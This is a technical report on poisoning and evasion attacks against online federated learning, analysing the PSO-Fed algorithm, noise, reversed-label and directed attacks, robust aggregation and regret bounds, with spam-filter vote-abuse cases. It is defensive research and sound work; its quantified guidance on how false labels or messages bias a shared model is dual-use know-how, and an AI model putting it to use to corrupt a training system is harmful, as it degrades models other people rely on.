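# Data poisoning, label poisoning and evasion attacks on online federated learning

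## How online federated learning works and where an attacker can interfere

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay spread across many devices or organisations, called clients. Each client fits the model to its own data and exchanges model parameters, never the raw data, with a central server. In online federated learning, the data arrive as a stream, and the clients use the model for predictions while they are still training it. For example, a smart electricity meter could forecast the next hour's demand, update the model with the actual demand an hour later, and then make the next forecast.

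The server cannot inspect the data behind a client's update, which gives a malicious client considerable opportunity to interfere. Research on online federated learning has mostly studied model poisoning, in which the client falsifies the parameters it sends. *Resilience in Online Federated Learning* (Lari, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) analyses this attack mathematically for PSO-Fed, an algorithm in which clients and server exchange only part of the model in each round. The paper names three other attacks as future work: data poisoning (corrupting the examples a client trains on), label poisoning (corrupting only the true values attached to those examples) and evasion (altering an input at the moment of prediction). It suggests trying these attacks on a network while PSO-Fed is running and measuring how the algorithm performs.

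Their follow-up papers do not cover this. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) uses PSO-Fed to train a model whose predictions come with error intervals. The attackers add random noise to the parameters they send, and later report false error scores when the server sets the width of the intervals. A longer paper, *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026), adds two other training attacks, one that reverses the sign of an update and one that hides a small shift inside the natural spread of honest updates. All of these attacks alter what the client reports to the server. Other researchers routinely test false labels, but the studies of poisoning defences tabulated in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli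 and colleagues, 2026) mostly used standard image collections such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which do not change during training.

### One round of training

A round of online federated learning runs as follows.

1. An input arrives at a client, for instance the temperature and the time of day.
2. The client predicts the target value with its current copy of the model.
3. The true value becomes known.
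4. The client compares it with the prediction and adjusts its copy of the model.
5. Some of the clients, picked by the server at random, send in their parameters.
6. The server averages what it has received.
7. The server sends the average to the clients it picks next, and these put it in place of their own copies.

Clients that the server does not select in a round keep learning from their own data streams. When the server next selects such a client, the shared model replaces the local one, and the client loses what it learned in between. In PSO-Fed, however, the server's values replace only the parameters exchanged in that round. The other parameters keep the client's own history, parts of which reach the server later. This makes no difference to falsified messages, but it might matter for corrupted data. The effect of a bad example from a round in which the client sent nothing can remain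 in the local model until the client next communicates with the server.

Unlike online federated learning, most federated learning trains on fixed datasets. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which every participant holds a private local dataset, passes over it several times per round, and uploads the result. Prediction on new data happens in a separate phase, so someone can test the finished model before anyone depends on it. A poisoned example in a fixed dataset also does its damage again on every pass, whereas an online client uses each example only once, so later clean examples can reduce the damage.

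The data stream helps the attacker too. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, point out that a malicious data supplier in an ordinary data centre often has to hand over all the poisoned data before training starts, whereas a federated client that keeps taking part can watch the model and adapt. Online training has no final round, so the client can keep adapting for as long as it takes part.

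### A running example

The simplest model that shows all of this is a linear one, and it is also the one that Lari and colleagues analysed in 2024. At each moment a client observes an input $\mathbf{x}$ and a target value $y$, related by

$$y = \mathbf{w}^{\star\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x} + \nu .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of five numbers, and $\mathbf{w}^\star$ is the list of five true parameters, which nobody knows and the clients are trying to find. The product $\mathbf{w}^{\star\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$ is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The last term, $\nu$, is random noise. Each true parameter equals $1/\sqrt{5}$, about 0.447, so $\mathbf{w}^\star$ has length 1.

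The server picks five of the 50 clients per round. The entries of $\mathbf{x}$ have mean zero and a variance that differs between clients, from 0.2 to 1.2. Heterogeneity, the degree to which honest clients' data differ, is therefore mild. The noise variance lies between 0.005 and 0.025. All these figures come from the simulations in the 2024 paper. Clients in those simulations usually exchanged one parameter per round, but in this report they exchange all five parameters unless partial sharing is the subject.

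These figures give a scale for judging the damage. Even a client that knew $\mathbf{w}^\star$ exactly would have a mean squared error of about 0.015, averaged over clients, because of the noise, and a useful model has to stay near that value. A model that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of about 0.715.

In step 4 of the round, the client applies this rule:

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \mu\,\mathbf{x}\,(y - \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}) .$$

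The list $\mathbf{w}$ holds the client's current parameters, and $\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$ is its prediction. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive if the prediction was too low. The step size $\mu$ is a small positive number that controls how much a single example changes the model. Multiplying by $\mathbf{x}$ changes each parameter in proportion to its input, so a parameter whose input was zero stays the same.

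Suppose all five parameters equal 0.4 in every copy of the model, and a client that the server has picked observes $\mathbf{x} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)$. The client predicts 1.2, but the true value is 1.4, so the error is 0.2. With $\mu = 0.1$, the first three parameters each rise by 0.02, to 0.42. If the other four picked clients send back 0.4 for every parameter, the server's new average is 0.404 for the first three parameters and 0.4 for the last two. The mean squared error over all clients falls from 0.0228 to 0.0220, a typical small improvement.

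### Four points of interference

An attacker can spoil this round in four places.

An attacker can target the **training label** by making the client record 0.4 as the true value instead of 1.4. The client's software still follows the protocol, but the error becomes −0.8, the client's first three parameters drop to 0.32, and the server's average for them drops to 0.384. The mean squared error rises to 0.0265.

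**The training input.** The label stays at 1.4, but the fifth entry of the stored input is 2 instead of 0. The model predicts 2.0 for this altered example, so the error is −0.6. The client's first three parameters fall to 0.34, and its fifth, which the honest example would not have changed, falls to 0.28. After averaging, the mean squared error is 0.0275. A client with widely scattered inputs occasionally produces a 2 anyway, so the altered example may not look unusual.

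**The message to the server.** The client ignores the result it calculated and sends 5 in every entry. This raises the server's average to 1.32 and the mean squared error to 2.68, nearly four times the error of a model that always predicts zero. The choice of 5 is arbitrary, and an extreme enough false label could do as much harm. However, a falsified message can move the model any distance in any direction, while a false label can move it only along the direction of $\mathbf{x}$, by an amount that depends on the step size.

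**The input at prediction time.** The attacker again puts a 2 in the fifth place, but now in step 2. The client predicts 2.0 instead of 1.2, so its error is 0.6 instead of 0.2. If it then trains on the correct record, the server's average is 0.404, the same as in the honest round.

| Where the attacker interferes | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can see | Does the model change? | Does the harm outlast the attack? |
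|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input (input poisoning) | A sensor, or the record the client trains on | The examples it tampers with; also the model, if it has access to the client | Yes, through a correctly computed update | Yes, until clean examples wear it away |
| Training label (label poisoning) | The source of the true value, such as a meter or a user giving feedback | As for training inputs | Yes, through a correctly computed update | Yes, until clean examples wear it away |
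| Message to the server (model poisoning) | The client's software, or its connection to the server | The parameters the server sent; with control of the client, its data too | Yes, directly at the server | Yes, until later rounds correct it |
| Input at prediction time (evasion) | The input the model receives | Anything from nothing to the current model | No | Not in the model, though a decision based on the bad prediction may stand |

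How precisely an attacker can target the model depends on their access to its parameters (the third column). Kairouz and colleagues distinguish attackers who cannot inspect the parameters, those who have an outdated copy, and those who have the current one. They consider attackers with no access the exception in federated learning, because the server sends the model to the participants. An attacker who has taken over a client therefore receives the model, but one who has only tampered with a thermometer does not. In the running example, the server picks a given client once in ten rounds on average, so an attacker with one client usually works from an old copy of the shared model, while an attacker with many clients has a more recent one.

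The sources differ on who carries out an evasion attack. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) says it is typically an outsider, while Nguyen and colleagues list the client as the attacker. Both descriptions fit, because anyone who can feed the model an input can try, and a client has the advantage of holding a copy of the model.

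### What the terms mean

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) already distinguished data poisoning from model poisoning. In "traditional" data poisoning, the attacker corrupts some fraction of the training data, while in model poisoning, a single malicious participant attacks the model through its updates. Usage of these terms has since changed, and the word "Byzantine" causes most of the confusion.

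The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. Kairouz and colleagues call an attack Byzantine if the attacker can make a component of the system produce any output. They also treat data poisoning as a special case of poisoning the update, since corrupted data alter what the client sends. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues use "Byzantine attack" for nearly all malicious behaviour by clients, including both kinds of poisoning and the use of fake identities. *FedGreed* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, counting flipped labels as data poisoning and the noise that a client adds to its update as the Byzantine attack. In the 2024 paper by Lari and colleagues, the introduction lists data, label and model poisoning as things a Byzantine client may do, but the conclusion treats "Byzantine" as a synonym for model poisoning.

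Papers also draw the line between data and model poisoning differently. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues define data poisoning to include altering the parameters sent to the server, which most other papers call model poisoning. P V and colleagues extend data poisoning to cover manipulating data at prediction time, although they also list evasion separately. Nguyen and colleagues object to treating evasion as poisoning because evasion leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Their distinction is better for a system that never stops learning, because an operator has to repair a model damaged by poisoning but may have nothing to repair after an evasion attack.

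The term "inference-time attack" has two meanings. Kairouz and colleagues use it as another name for evasion. Lari and colleagues apply it to attempts to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which is a privacy question and a separate subject.

From here on, a Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything at all, and a client with poisoned data is a restricted case of it. Model poisoning means falsifying the message to the server. Data poisoning means corrupting training examples while the client's software follows the protocol. It covers both input poisoning, which changes the features, and label poisoning, which changes only the target values. (Lari and colleagues list label poisoning beside data poisoning rather than under it.)

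Evasion means altering an input at prediction time without changing the model. In a stream, the client normally trains on the same input it has just used for a prediction. If the altered input is also used in the update, the attack is both evasion in step 2 and input poisoning in step 4.

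## Model poisoning in online federated learning, the case already analysed

Researchers have analysed model poisoning in online federated learning in two ways. Lari and colleagues assumed a simple attack, in which malicious clients add random noise to their messages, and derived a formula for the resulting error. Other groups let malicious clients send any message and studied how much loss builds up over time.

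### PSO-Fed, one round at a time

*Communication-Efficient Online Federated Learning Framework for Nonlinear Regression* (2021) proposed partial-sharing online federated learning (PSO-Fed) to reduce communication and did not consider attackers. In simulations, PSO-Fed performed as well as an algorithm that exchanged the whole model, and it used a fifth of the traffic. With only one parameter per exchange, it learned more slowly but reached a similar final error.

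PSO-Fed changes only how clients and server exchange parameters. Suppose the model has $D$ parameters and a client exchanges $M$ of them per round.

1. The server sends each client it has randomly picked $M$ parameters of the shared model, and these replace the client's own values.
2. Every client, picked or not, learns from its new example as usual.
3. Each picked client sends $M$ parameters back, not necessarily the ones it received.
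4. The server fills the gaps in each message with its own current values and averages the completed lists.

In symbols, the last step is

$$\bar{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{new}} = \bar{\mathbf{w}} + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k}\mathbf{S}_k\,(\mathbf{w}_k - \bar{\mathbf{w}}),$$

where the sum runs over the $P$ picked clients, $\mathbf{w}_k$ is client $k$'s copy and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the shared model. The matrix $\mathbf{S}_k$ has $M$ ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so client $k$ affects only the parameters it sent.

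In the honest round of the running example, one client's first three parameters rose from 0.4 to 0.42. With $M = 1$ the client sends only one of them, say the first. The server's value for that parameter becomes 0.404, as before, but the second and third stay at 0.4. The client keeps its updates to those two and may send them later.

A malicious client in the analysis by Lari and colleagues does all of this correctly until it sends its parameters. Then, with probability $p_a$, it adds random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_B^2$ to each parameter it sends. If the client above drew +0.5 for its first parameter, it would send 0.92 and the server's value would become 0.504. The noise goes only into the message, so the malicious client's own copy stays accurate. (Corrupted training data would spoil that copy too.)

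### Three sources of error

Lari and colleagues proved that PSO-Fed stays unbiased under this attack because the noise has mean zero. Averaged over many runs, the parameters still converge to $\mathbf{w}^\star$, provided the step size $\mu$ is below 2 divided by the largest input variance, or about 1.7 in the running example. In any single run, however, the parameters keep scattering around the true values. Keeping that scatter bounded requires a much smaller step, below 0.245 in one of their simulated networks.

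The scatter determines the steady-state error, for which they derived a formula with three terms:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{E}_\phi + \mathcal{E}_\omega + \mathcal{E}_\Theta .$$

The first term, $\mathcal{E}_\phi$, comes from noise in the training data, some of which enters the model with every learning step. The attack produces the second term, $\mathcal{E}_\omega$, and does not affect the other two. The third, $\mathcal{E}_\Theta$, is the noise in the target values that no model can predict, about 0.015 in the running example.

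Partial sharing shrinks the attack term because malicious clients send less noise. A malicious client that sends $M$ parameters adds noise with an expected squared size of $p_a M \sigma_B^2$, compared with $p_a D \sigma_B^2$ if it sends all $D$. In their longer 2026 paper, Lari and colleagues showed that the ratio $M/D$ is exact for each message. They also warned that the steady-state error need not shrink by the same factor, because partial sharing changes how the model learns. In their simulation with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, exchanging a fifth of the parameters instead of all reduced the error by a factor of about 2.4, although it reduced the noise per message by a factor of 5.

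The update equations suggest a second benefit of partial sharing. Under full sharing, the selected clients overwrite their copies with the server's noisy model and send it back after a single learning step. If a client exchanges only one parameter in five, it usually sends back a parameter it did not just receive. That parameter reflects what the client has learned from its own data, which helps reduce the noise.

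Partial sharing also increases the data-noise term $\mathcal{E}_\phi$, because clients average their models with each other less and noise from their own data stays in their copies for longer. Lari and colleagues calculated this term and the attack term for networks with 5 and 15 malicious clients out of 50. The attack term fell by more than the data-noise term rose, so the total error fell.

### Why a very small step makes the attack worse

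Without an attack, a smaller step size eventually gives a more accurate model, because each noisy example moves the model less. Noise in the messages changes this, as a model with a single parameter shows.

Let $e = w^\star - w$ be the error in the parameter. One learning step followed by attack noise $\delta$ gives

$$e_{\text{new}} = (1 - \mu x^2)\,e - \mu x \nu - \delta .$$

Now square both sides and average. The products of different terms vanish, because $\nu$ and $\delta$ are independent of everything else and have mean zero. For small $\mu$ this leaves

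$$\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{new}}^2] \approx (1 - 2\mu r)\,\mathbb{E}[e^2] + \mu^2 r \sigma_\nu^2 + v ,$$

where $r$ is the variance of the input, $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the variance of the data noise, and $v$ is the variance of the attack noise that enters the model per round. The error has settled when $\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{new}}^2]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] \approx \frac{\mu\sigma_\nu^2}{2} + \frac{v}{2\mu r} .$$

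Each round, learning removes a share $2\mu r$ of the squared error, and the attack adds $v$. Halving the step size halves that share but does not change $v$, so the damage from the attack doubles.

Multiplying by $r$ converts this into a prediction error. With the noise in the target added, the total is $\sigma_\nu^2 + \mu r \sigma_\nu^2/2 + v/(2\mu)$, which has the same three parts as the full formula. It is smallest at

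$$\mu^* = \sqrt{\frac{v}{r\sigma_\nu^2}} .$$

The effect is large in the running example. Let five of the 50 clients be malicious, with $p_a = 0.25$ and $\sigma_B^2 = 0.25$, and let everyone exchange all five parameters. For Gaussian inputs, the update rule implies that the server's model settles at about these mean squared errors:

| Step size $\mu$ | No attack | Noise attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0151 | 0.33 |
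| 0.03 | 0.0152 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.0156 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.0163 | 0.035 |

Lari and colleagues calculated an optimum of about 0.03 for PSO-Fed, and their simulations agreed. In the table, the error is still falling at 0.2, but this is the error of the server's copy under full sharing. Lari and colleagues averaged the error over the clients' own copies, with one parameter exchanged at a time. Each client therefore receives a given parameter only once in 50 rounds, so little of the attack noise reaches it. It also learns mostly alone, so the noise in its own data matters more. With five malicious clients, the noise variance on the server's copy of a parameter is roughly 0.001, by a rough estimate, and one fiftieth of that, 0.00002, reaches a client per round. The one-dimensional formula then gives an optimum of about 0.04, close to the reported value.

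In one dimension, the best step size grows with the square root of $v$, so noise with four times the variance calls for a step twice as large. Operators rarely know how strong an attack will be, so they can't rely on 0.03 as a general recommendation. However, Lari and colleagues reported the same 0.03 both when they varied the number of attackers and when they varied the noise, possibly because their formula is an approximation that drops all terms beyond $\mu^2$.

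### What the simulations tested

The first simulation compared PSO-Fed with four other algorithms in a network of 100 clients, with the server picking five per round. The malicious clients attacked every time, with a noise variance of 0.25. Of the four, Online-Fed exchanges complete models with a random subset of clients. The other three compress their messages: SignSGD sends only the signs of the gradients, CS-Fed uses one-bit compressed sensing, and QS-Fed uses a summary called a count sketch. All five algorithms had the same communication budget.

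PSO-Fed had the lowest error for every number of malicious clients tested. Online-Fed matched it when there were no malicious clients, but its error rose faster as their number grew. CS-Fed came close to PSO-Fed but needed more computation.

This comparison is weak evidence of how well PSO-Fed works as a defence, because the other methods were designed to save communication, not to withstand attacks. The longer 2026 paper included a better test, in which the server replaced the average with the median of the values it received for each parameter. This reduced the error under the noise attack by a factor of about 23, roughly ten times the improvement from partial sharing. Adding partial sharing to the median still reduced the error slightly further and cut the traffic by 80%.

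The remaining simulations in the 2024 paper used 50 clients, mostly with 5 or 15 of them malicious, and noise variances from 0 to 1. The error rose with the number of parameters exchanged and with the attack probability. It depended on the number of attackers and the noise variance only through their product, so 5 clients adding noise with variance 0.75 caused the same error as 15 with variance 0.25. This follows from the formula, because the variances of independent noises add. The attack probability enters the formula in the same way, so attacking half as often with twice the variance should leave the error unchanged.

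The product rule makes noise attacks easy to compare, but the theory and simulations both make the restrictive assumptions that the true parameters never change, the input statistics stay constant, and the model is linear. The 2026 paper also tested a neural network with about 211,000 parameters that predicts the release year of songs. With two of ten clients adding noise, the prediction intervals averaged 27.6 years when clients exchanged 30% of the parameters and 28.9 years when they exchanged all of them. The standard deviation over five runs was about 4 years, so any benefit from exchanging fewer parameters was small.

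### What random noise leaves out

A real attacker would probably not add noise with mean zero. Suppose the five malicious clients in the table attack equally often but always add +0.5 to every parameter, instead of noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The size of the falsification is the same, but the errors no longer cancel. At a step size $\mu$ of 0.1, the server's mean squared error rises from 0.050 to about 0.17. At 0.01, it rises from 0.33 to about 11.5, compared with 0.715 for a model that always predicts zero. As the step size shrinks, the error from random noise grows in proportion to $1/\mu$, while the error from a constant push grows with $1/\mu^2$. The constant push also biases the model.

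The noise model also does not cover collusion, because each malicious client draws its noise independently. If all the malicious clients picked in a round added the same noise, its variance in the average would grow with the square of their number, and the product rule would fail.

These attackers also do not adapt their noise to the current model, to what honest clients send, or to which parameters they exchange in that round. Lari and colleagues leave open what would happen if attackers could see the sharing pattern and exploit it.

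Their 2026 simulations tested two directed attacks. In the first, 40 of 100 clients reversed and slightly amplified their updates. Plain averaging with full sharing diverged, whereas PSO-Fed sharing a fifth of the parameters stayed stable, with an error 6% above that of the median. The second attack hid a small shift inside the natural spread of honest updates, and partial sharing then gave an error about 30% higher than plain averaging with full sharing. The benefit of partial sharing therefore depends on the attack, and the proof for random noise does not automatically extend to corrupted data, which usually push the model in a consistent direction.

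### Arbitrary messages and regret

If malicious clients can send anything, the model may never settle at a steady-state error. Analyses of this case use regret, which compares the losses the model actually incurred with those of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\mathbf{w}_t) - \min_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\mathbf{w}) .$$

Here $f_t$ is the average loss of the honest clients in round $t$, and $T$ is the number of rounds. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, which means the average gap per round between the model and the best fixed one shrinks to zero. If regret is linear, it grows in proportion to $T$ and the gap persists. The noise attack on the running example already causes linear regret. At a step size of 0.1, the error exceeds the unavoidable 0.015 by about 0.035 per round, which adds up to about 35 after 1,000 rounds.

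Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, studied a system in which every client reports to the server in every round. With plain averaging, malicious clients can make the regret as large as they like. The server therefore used a robust aggregation rule, such as the median or the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. For a broad class of such rules, with fewer than half of the clients malicious, they proved an upper bound on regret whose dominant term is

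$$\frac{2}{m}\,C_\alpha^2\,\sigma^2\,T .$$

The constant $m$ measures how sharply the losses curve. The constant $\sigma$ bounds the distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, so it measures heterogeneity. The constant $C_\alpha$ depends on the aggregation rule and the malicious share $\alpha$. For the trimmed mean, $C_\alpha^2$ is about 0.14 with 10% malicious clients and 6 with 40%, up to a constant factor. A good rule can therefore keep the regret per round low but cannot bring it to zero.

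They also showed that the bound is tight, with an example of three clients and a model with one parameter $w$. Two clients are honest. The first has loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, which is lowest at $w=a$, and the second has loss $\frac{1}{2}(w+a)^2$, which is lowest at $w=-a$. Their average loss is lowest at $w=0$. If the model starts at $a$, the first client reports $a$ and the second reports something lower. The third client, which is malicious, also reports $a$, so the median is $a$ and the model never moves. The honest clients' average loss is then $a^2$ per round instead of $\frac{1}{2}a^2$, so the regret is $\frac{1}{2}a^2T$.

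No rule would solve this without extra information. If the first and third clients were the honest ones, $a$ would be the best value, but the server would receive the same messages. The malicious client does not need to falsify a message, since a client that trained on false target values of $a$ would send the same one.

Dong and colleagues obtained a much better result for honest clients whose losses are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all draw their data from one unchanging source. The honest clients then differ only by chance. Each client bases its update on a running average of its past gradients, a technique called momentum, so these differences fade and a malicious client has less disagreement to exploit. The expected regret grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, or with $\log T$ if the step size decreases over time.

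Both conditions are necessary. If the clients' data has no common source, momentum also fails in the three-client example. To see why momentum is needed, suppose that the clients don't use it, that each honest client draws one of the two losses by a coin flip in every round, and that the malicious client always reports a step towards $a$. The median then moves towards $-a$ only if both honest clients draw the loss that moves the model towards $-a$, which happens a quarter of the time. On average the model settles at $a/2$ instead of 0, and the regret is at least $a^2T/8$.

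Simulations with 30 clients, five of them malicious, mostly agreed with the theory. In linear regression on identically distributed data, the robust rules alone had linear regret when the attackers reversed the signs of their messages, and adding momentum made it sublinear. On data that differed between groups of clients, regret was linear even without an attack, and momentum sometimes increased it. The running example is closer to the identically distributed case because all honest clients share the same true parameters, which would not hold for households with different habits.

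Wen, Li and Lau (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Online Federated Learning with Applications to Network Traffic Classification*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Their setting also includes clients that send arbitrary updates, and they proved that their algorithm, BROFL, has sublinear regret under conditions they describe as mild. Given the three-client example, those conditions must exclude some kinds of disagreement between honest clients. They tested BROFL on detecting anomalies in real network traffic and identifying which application had produced the traffic. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were correct, was at least 37% higher than those of two other online methods and close to that of the best classifier trained offline.

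Later work has met the same limit or used extra information to avoid it. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) derived linear bounds for dynamic regret, which compares the system with the best decision in each round instead of one fixed model. The paper attributes these bounds to the same cause, which is that aggregation is never exact when honest participants differ, so errors accumulate. In *Online Decentralized Federated Multi-task Learning With Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), clients judge each other's messages by physical evidence such as radio signal strength. In simulations, regret was sublinear even when most clients were malicious. *Zeroth-order Algorithms for Distributed Online Optimization against Byzantine Edge Attacks* (2025) proved sublinear dynamic regret when the attacker controls communication links but not participants.

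Some researchers bound the prediction error directly. *Byzantine-tolerant federated Gaussian process regression for streaming data* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhu, 2022) does so for a method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The bound holds if fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious. Each client combines the shared model with one trained only on its own data. *Byzantine-resilient federated online learning* (2026) takes the same approach and calculates how much accuracy a client gains over learning alone.

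*Robust decentralized online learning* begins to shift the focus from falsified messages to falsified data. In its setting, malicious data generators manipulate network traffic features to cause wrong classifications. Some target a particular class, while others aim for general disruption. All three proposed algorithms have sublinear regret bounds.

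## Label poisoning, or how false labels move a model that keeps learning

An attacker often does not need to break into a device to poison labels, because many online systems get their labels from users.

### Where false labels come from

Spam filters provide the best-documented cases. Many filters learn partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", so anyone who controls many accounts also controls many labels. In June 2010 Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers, claiming that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). The complaint put the number at up to 200,000 messages a day (MediaPost, *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*). An associate of the defendants then allegedly showed Microsoft the statistics from these labels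 as evidence that users wanted the messages, and Microsoft unblocked them. If so, the false labels misled the company's staff as well as its filter. Virus Bulletin (2010) advised developers of other filters that learn from users to keep the case in mind.

Spammers later automated the method. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider and found bots voting "not spam" from hijacked accounts. Because of these votes, the provider took longer to block the spammers' servers. A clustering method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, all by mass reporting of spam as "not spam". It gives no figure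 for how far the classifier moved.

All of these filters were central, and their operators could look at individual votes. The server of a federated filter would never see the votes, so it could not use a method like the one that found the 1.1 million accounts.

Attackers can abuse other kinds of feedback in the same way. Bursztein describes a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. If a system treats clicks as a sign of interest, a script can produce false labels by clicking. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) concerns language models, which developers fine-tune on ratings from users they cannot vet. Some false labels are accidental. For example, if an electrician fits a current sensor the wrong way round, it records consumption with the wrong sign.

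### Reversed labels in the running example

The reversed sign is also the easiest case to calculate. The figures here come from the update rule of the running example, not from a published experiment. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the clients records $-y$ wherever the true value is $y$, and for now let every input entry have variance 1. The data of those clients are then perfectly consistent, but they fit the parameters $-\mathbf{w}^\star$ instead of the true $\mathbf{w}^\star$.

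Averaged over inputs and noise, one learning step moves an honest client's model by $\mu(\mathbf{w}^\star - \mathbf{w})$ and a malicious client's model by $\mu(-\mathbf{w}^\star - \mathbf{w})$. The server picks clients at random, so under full sharing the shared model moves on average by

$$\mu\left[(1-f)(\mathbf{w}^\star - \mathbf{w}) + f(-\mathbf{w}^\star - \mathbf{w})\right] = \mu\left[(1-2f)\,\mathbf{w}^\star - \mathbf{w}\right].$$

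The model stops moving at $\mathbf{w} = (1-2f)\,\mathbf{w}^\star$. With five malicious clients out of 50, $f$ is 0.1 and each parameter settles around 0.358 instead of 0.447. The added squared error is $(2f)^2$ times the squared length of $\mathbf{w}^\star$, or 0.04. The unavoidable noise in the PSO-Fed simulations averages 0.015, so the attack makes the total error nearly four times as large.

The step size multiplies the whole expression, so it does not change where the expression reaches zero. A smaller step reduces the effect of false and true labels equally.

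The added error grows with the square of $f$, so the number of attackers matters a great deal. One malicious client in 50 adds only 0.0016, three add 0.0144 and almost double the total error, and 25 reduce the model to predicting zero. Nguyen and colleagues describe label flipping as simple and effective, since it requires no knowledge of the model, but they also cite a counterargument that averaging dilutes the false labels until they do little harm. This example helps settle the disagreement, because dilution protects the model well against one attacker but poorly against five.

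The error also depends on how far the false labels can be from the true ones. Clients that record $-5y$ instead of $y$ pull the model towards $-5\mathbf{w}^\star$, and five such clients add an error of 0.36. Limiting the range of accepted labels would reduce this error, but it could not catch clients that record $-y$, because the inputs are symmetric around zero and $-y$ is as plausible as $y$.

### Why partial sharing should not remove the bias

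Partial sharing limits how much message noise reaches the server, but false labels change the client's own model. A damaged parameter that the client does not send in one round stays damaged and can reach the server in a later round.

The update equations of Lari and colleagues make this precise. Let $m = M/D$ be the share of parameters exchanged, and let $q$ be the chance that a given client receives a given parameter in a given round, which is $m$ times the chance that the server picks the client. Write $\bar{\mathbf{s}}$ for the expected server model and $\bar{\mathbf{c}}$ for the expected client model, averaged over all clients. With equal input variances of 1 and reversed labels at a fraction $f$ of the clients, the averaged equations become

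$$\bar{\mathbf{c}}_{\text{new}} = (1-\mu)\left[q\,\bar{\mathbf{s}} + (1-q)\,\bar{\mathbf{c}}\right] + \mu(1-2f)\,\mathbf{w}^\star ,$$

$$\bar{\mathbf{s}}_{\text{new}} = (1-m)\,\bar{\mathbf{s}} + m\left\{(1-\mu)\left[m\,\bar{\mathbf{s}} + (1-m)\,\bar{\mathbf{c}}\right] + \mu(1-2f)\,\mathbf{w}^\star\right\}.$$

If both averages equal $(1-2f)\,\mathbf{w}^\star$, both lines return the same value, whatever $m$ and $\mu$ are. Exchanging one parameter instead of five affects only how fast the model reaches that value. Partial sharing should therefore leave the bias in the server's model unchanged, a prediction that an experiment can test.

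A test could easily miss the effect by measuring the wrong copy of the model. An honest client recovers between exchanges by training on its own clean data. With a step size of 0.1 and input variances of 0.7, the average in the running example, and ignoring random scatter, the server's bias adds 0.028 to its own error. It adds about 0.014 to an honest client's error under full sharing, and about 0.005 if clients exchange one parameter at a time. Partial sharing would appear to work if the experimenter looked only at honest clients. The malicious clients' copies meanwhile drift further towards $-\mathbf{w}^\star$, so an average over all clients would mix two opposite effects.

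The assumption of equal variances is also restrictive. Under full sharing, a client influences the model in proportion to the variance of its inputs, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 in the running example. The bias adds about 0.076 to the server's error if the five malicious clients have the largest variances, but only about 0.004 if they have the smallest. With one parameter exchanged at a time and a step size of 0.1, clients train longer on their own data and get closer to their own solutions, so their influence becomes more equal. Partial sharing therefore halves the added error in the first case, to about 0.037, and makes it about four times as large in the second, at about 0.015.

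### Three responses to the step size

False labels do not always push the model in a consistent direction. A careless or merely disruptive client might add zero-mean random noise to its labels. The model then still settles around $\mathbf{w}^\star$, and the noise only increases the scatter, as measurement noise does. The added error is roughly proportional to $\mu$.

The table compares noisy labels with reversed labels and with the noisy messages from the previous section. In each case, five of the 50 clients are malicious, and all clients exchange all five parameters. The inputs are Gaussian with their original variances, and the malicious clients' variances are typical of the whole network. The noisy and reversed labels have the same mean squared difference from the true labels. Each entry is the mean squared error of the server's model, which would be between 0.015 and 0.016 without an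 attack.

| Step size $\mu$ | Noise in messages | Reversed labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.027 |
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.040 |

Noise in messages does the most damage when the step size is small, whereas noisy labels do almost no damage at that size. Reversed labels cause a bias, and they also cause some scatter because the group of clients picked each round contains more malicious clients in some rounds than in others. A smaller step size reduces the scatter, but the bias keeps the error above 0.043.

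Raising the step size $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.2 cuts the error from noisy messages by almost 90% but nearly doubles the error from reversed labels, so an operator who does not know which attack to expect has no safe step size.

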